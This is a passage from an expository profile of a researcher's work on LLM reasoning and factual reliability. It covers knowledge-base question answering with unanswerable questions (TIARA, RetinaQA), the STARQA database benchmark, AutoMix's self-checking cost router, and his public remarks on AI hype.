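PuzzleBench's figures also suggest that better models gain more from a solver. Compared with answering alone, writing programs that called the solver, with feedback and reruns, raised Mixtral's score by 13 points, GPT-3.5-Turbo's by 31 and GPT-4-Turbo's by 63. Three models are a small sample, and a model that already scores 95% alone can gain at most 5 points. But on puzzles too large for a model to work through, its score depends on whether it can state the rules correctly, and stronger models are better at that. Stronger models have also made the apparatus that Mittal and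 colleagues built around GPT-4-Turbo largely unnecessary. Coding agents now write a program, run it, read the error messages and repair it by themselves, and they can call Z3 like any other software.

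## Factual reliability and hype

A solver can report that a puzzle has no solution, but an LLM that lacks a fact often makes up a plausible one. Researchers call this a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. It is harder to catch than a wrong Sudoku solution, because a reader can't check a name or a date against the question. Mausam's group studied the problem in programs that answer questions from a knowledge base, a store of facts in a fixed, machine-readable form. The problem is easiest to identify there because the store either contains the answer or doesn't.

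### When the answer is missing

These programs translate a question into a formal query and run it. Suppose the knowledge base records that the researcher C. Manning works at Stanford. To find out where Manning works, the program looks up Manning, follows the relation "works at" and returns Stanford. If nobody entered that fact, the same query is correct but returns nothing. If the knowledge base has no "works at" relation, no correct query exists. Either way, the program should report that it has no answer. Users rarely know what a knowledge base contains, so they are bound to ask some questions it cannot answer.

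The standard benchmarks for answering questions from a knowledge base contained only answerable questions, so a program could do well without ever declining to answer. Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022), in *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, built a benchmark that tests whether programs decline when they should. They took about 50,000 existing questions and deleted parts of the knowledge base until a third of the questions had no answer. They deleted obscure items more often than well-known ones because real knowledge bases are more likely to be missing obscure items.

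One question was which football leagues share a league system with the Highland Football League. The full knowledge base contains seven answers. After the group deleted the relation between leagues and systems, a program substituted a different relation and in effect answered which leagues play the same sport. It returned 152 leagues, including the Scottish Premier League, one of the original seven. A user would see a long list that included a familiar name, with nothing to show that the program had answered a different question.

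The group tried to teach three programs to decline unanswerable questions. It trained TIARA, the best of them, first on answerable questions only, then on unanswerable ones as well. Finally, the group added confidence thresholds below which TIARA declined to answer.

| TIARA's results (%) | Answerable: score for the answers | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
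| Trained on answerable questions | 82.8 | 59.0 | 9.0 |
| Trained on both kinds | 81.0 | 86.8 | 52.3 |
| Trained on both, with thresholds | 76.0 | 91.3 | 69.8 |

The result in the first row is weaker than it looks. TIARA returned nothing for 59% of the unanswerable questions, but usually because it had written a wrong query that happened to have no results. Another wrong query might return something, as the football query did. Whoever maintains the knowledge base also needs to know why a question is unanswerable, to decide whether to enter a missing fact or add a new kind of relation.

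Training TIARA on unanswerable questions lowered its score on answerable questions by less than two points and raised its score on unanswerable ones by 28. Adding thresholds then lowered the first score by another 5 points and raised the second by only 4.5. If a wrong answer and a needless refusal are equally bad, the thresholds are worth adding only when more than half of all questions are unanswerable. They make more sense where a wrong answer does real damage. By the group's stricter measure, which requires the exact query, the version with thresholds was the best overall, at 72.6%. TIARA had reached 79.2% on answerable questions when it didn't have to handle unanswerable ones.

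Gaps were harder to spot when the rest of the question looked familiar. RnG-KBQA, another of the three programs, got 87% of unanswerable questions right when nothing in them had appeared in its answerable training questions, but 71% when they mixed familiar relations with a missing one.

Most earlier programs wrote a query piece by piece, and their confidence in it was a poor guide to whether any query fitted the question. *RetinaQA* (Faldu, Bhattacharya and Mausam, 2024) instead collects candidate queries and scores each one against the question. It finds some candidates by following chains of facts, which fails if a fact in the chain is missing. It builds others from templates, filling the blanks with relations that exist in the knowledge base, without looking at the facts. If the best candidate scores too low, it reports that no query is possible. Otherwise it runs that query, and if the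 result is empty, it reports that the data are missing.

By the strict measure, RetinaQA got 77.5% of all questions right and 82.1% of the unanswerable ones. The best older program in the same test got 68.2% overall. RetinaQA's score on unanswerable questions fell to 20.7% without the parts that make and fill the templates.

All the gaps in these tests come from deletions. Patidar and colleagues left out questions with a false premise, such as which European university Manning works at. The programs also relied on BERT and T5, language models far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT. The problem is harder for a chatbot that answers from memory, because it has no separate store to query and so never gets an empty result. Its developers still have to balance wrong answers against needless refusals. Mausam gave a keynote on unanswerable questions in August 2024. His group's *Iterative Repair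 with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability* (2024) deals with knowledge bases with only a few training examples.

### Questions that need calculation

A database can contain everything needed to answer a question without stating the answer. For example, finding out which football champions would have lost the title if a win had earned only two points means recalculating every league table. Maddela, Xie and colleagues (2025) wrote 362 such questions for *STARQA*, mostly while Mausam was at Bloomberg. The questions cover three databases, on films, European football and a Brazilian online shop. The group took 15 to 30 minutes to program each reference answer. They gave the LLMs a full description of each database and used unambiguous names, so that the difficulty would lie in the reasoning.

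The usual approach is to have an LLM write a query in SQL, the standard database language. LLMs had passed 90% on popular benchmarks for this, but SQL is clumsy for some calculations. The film database, for instance, stores a film's genres in one cell, separated by commas, and its version of SQL has no built-in way to split them. On one question about genres, every SQL query GPT-4.1 wrote crashed. So the group had LLMs fetch the data with SQL and do the rest in Python.

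The models were bad at judging when they needed Python. Claude 3.7 used it for 85% of the questions, and only slightly less often on those it got right with SQL alone, although every extra step can introduce an error. The group replaced the model's judgement with a form of self-consistency, which JEEBench had used to decide when to leave a question blank. The LLM answered three times with SQL alone. If two answers matched, the system kept that answer. Otherwise it used Python. The last column of the table gives the better of two versions of this method.

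| Correct answers on STARQA (%) | From memory | SQL alone | SQL, then Python if answers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.5 | 43.8 | 48.3 |
| o1 | 11.6 | 39.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 37.2 | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.1 | 29.9 | 44.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 4.9 | 35.7 | 44.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.7 | 11.4 | 18.3 |

The right answer was often available but was not used. If someone had always picked the better of o1's SQL and Python answers, the model would have scored 56.8%.

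Web search did not reliably substitute for access to the databases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web but not the databases, correctly answered 65% of the questions about football, for which league tables and records are widely available online. That was more than any model that used the database. It correctly answered only 4% of the film questions and 3% of the shop questions.

Most of the errors were small slips in logic. One query did not restrict a list to films, and one program treated episodes with no season number as a separate season. These mistakes are hard to notice because the code runs and returns a neat table. Someone who would have needed half an hour to work out the answer is unlikely to spot the mistake by looking at the table.

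These scores come from 2024 and 2025 models that, unlike the coding agents of late 2026, followed a fixed sequence of steps and corrected their code only when it failed. *RDL-Bench* (2026), which calls STARQA the closest work to its own, adds questions that require predictions from a database.

### A small model checks itself

In 2023 GPT-4 cost far more to run than smaller models, which were good enough for many questions. Saving money by using a smaller model depends partly on whether it can detect its own errors. *AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) has a small model answer first, using a passage supplied with the question. The same model then reads the passage, the question and its own answer, and labels the answer correct or incorrect. It does this several times, and the share of "correct" labels serves as its confidence score. A separate program, the router, decides whether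 to keep the answer or send the question to GPT-4.

In one example, the passage says that Shen Nong, a Chinese emperor, first drank tea in about 2737 BC. Llama 2 13B answered that he drank it in 1990. When the same model checked this answer, it pointed out that the passage doesn't mention 1990 and marked the answer incorrect.

The savings are easy to work out. Say the small model's answer costs 1 unit, the check another 1 and GPT-4 60, which was the ratio for GPT-3.5. If the router sends 40% of questions to GPT-4, the average cost is

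1 + 1 + 0.4 × 60 = 26

units, against 60 for using GPT-4 every time. Across five sets of questions, AutoMix cut costs by more than half for comparable performance.

The self-checks were useful but noisy. On three of the five datasets, the share of correct answers always rose with confidence. Two of the nine confidence levels broke this pattern on QASPER, which asks about research papers, and the pattern did not hold reliably on QuALITY, which uses long articles and stories. The test was also lenient, counting an answer as correct if it overlapped even slightly with the reference answer. The results show that confidence and accuracy tended to rise together, but not that a model with 80% confidence is right 80% of the time.

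Some disagreements between the check and the reference answers are hard to score. In one, the small model answered that a badly burned boy in a news story would never recover, and the check rejected this because the story said he was recovering. The reference answer was "a lifelong recovery", so Aggarwal and colleagues count the rejection as a mistake, though it seems defensible. In another, the check accepted "steamed" as what happens to green tea after picking, which the passage supports. The benchmark's own answer, "prune it", was wrong.

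Because the checks are noisy, the router doesn't take them at face value. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a version of the models in Mausam's doctorate for cases where the true situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is how well each model would do on the question, and the router has only the confidence score to go on. It learns from as few as 50 examples what each score tends to mean, then picks the action with the highest expected value of

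*P* − λ*C*

where *P* is performance, *C* is cost and λ sets how much the user cares about cost. Mausam's CV lists a 2013 paper that applied the same kind of model to crowdsourced work.

The router can also learn that some questions are too hard for either model. With Mistral 7B on the research papers, very low confidence was often a sign of this, so the router saved money by returning the small model's answer. That is sensible if the aim is accuracy per dollar, but the user gets an answer that is probably wrong. In a system built for reliability, very low confidence would be a good reason to decline to answer, as RetinaQA does.

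The self-check also depends on having a passage to check against. Aggarwal and colleagues say they did not design AutoMix for factual questions that come without one. On those questions, the model would have to check its answer against the same memory that produced it, so if it has learned a wrong date, it may well approve that date.

### Hype, in public and in class

Mausam spoke up for AI in public long before ChatGPT. According to his homepage, he went on an NDTV debate show in September 2014 "to defend Artificial Intelligence". He also writes there that his online AI course, which he repeats every year, draws about 40,000 students.

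After ChatGPT's release, he appeared on panels on Sansad TV, the Indian parliament's channel, in February, April and November 2023 and in September 2025. The first was a month before GPT-4's release and the last was a month after GPT-5's. He also joined a Doordarshan panel about jobs in March 2023, commented on ChatGPT in education for two Times of India articles in March and April 2023, and recorded the Wipro podcast on LLMs in March 2024.

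His interview with AIhub in June 2024 is more informative. GPT-4o was then a month old, and reasoning models had not yet come out. He said that "AI became the hype" and that researchers flocked to the field because it was the next "in" thing, not because they wanted to think about its fundamental questions. His complaint was about researchers' motives across the whole field since 2013, not about chatbots, and he did not say that AI was overrated.

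In the same interview he called the progress since 2002 "humongous". He recalled that when he started, the only big success anyone talked about was Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov, and people generally laughed at talk of very powerful AI. As datasets and models grew, researchers faced the possibility that AI would change the world in ways once found only in science fiction. He also said that applied research had begun to show real successes, and that other researchers had started asking what guardrails AI needs to be fair and accountable.

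Mausam covers both the limits and the successes of large language models in *LLMs*, the slides for his spring 2026 course on language processing. He based them on slides by seven other people, so the wording may not be his, but he chose to teach from them. The limits they list are those of GPT-3, a model from 2020, which lost coherence over long passages and had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. *LLMs* also says, in the past tense, that people believed GPT-3 was "glorified interpolation", meaning that it only filled in between examples it had seen, but doesn't say whether they were right.

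Later slides give evidence that is hard to reconcile with a simple version of that view. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised GPT-3's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The slides also describe "emergent" abilities, which appear in large models without being trained directly, and cite studies in which GPT-3 solved complex analogies and GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on tests of understanding other people's false beliefs. They quote Salman Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, who compared GPT-4 to an A student and the earlier version to a solid B student.

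The same lecture covers the problems with training on text from the web. Much of it is copyrighted, some of it contains private information, and American authors wrote a disproportionate share, which probably skews the models' topics and opinions. Hallucination has its own slide, next to privacy and abuse. A timeline of the years since GPT-4 then runs from open models and retrieval systems, which look up documents before answering, to the reasoning models and agents of 2025.
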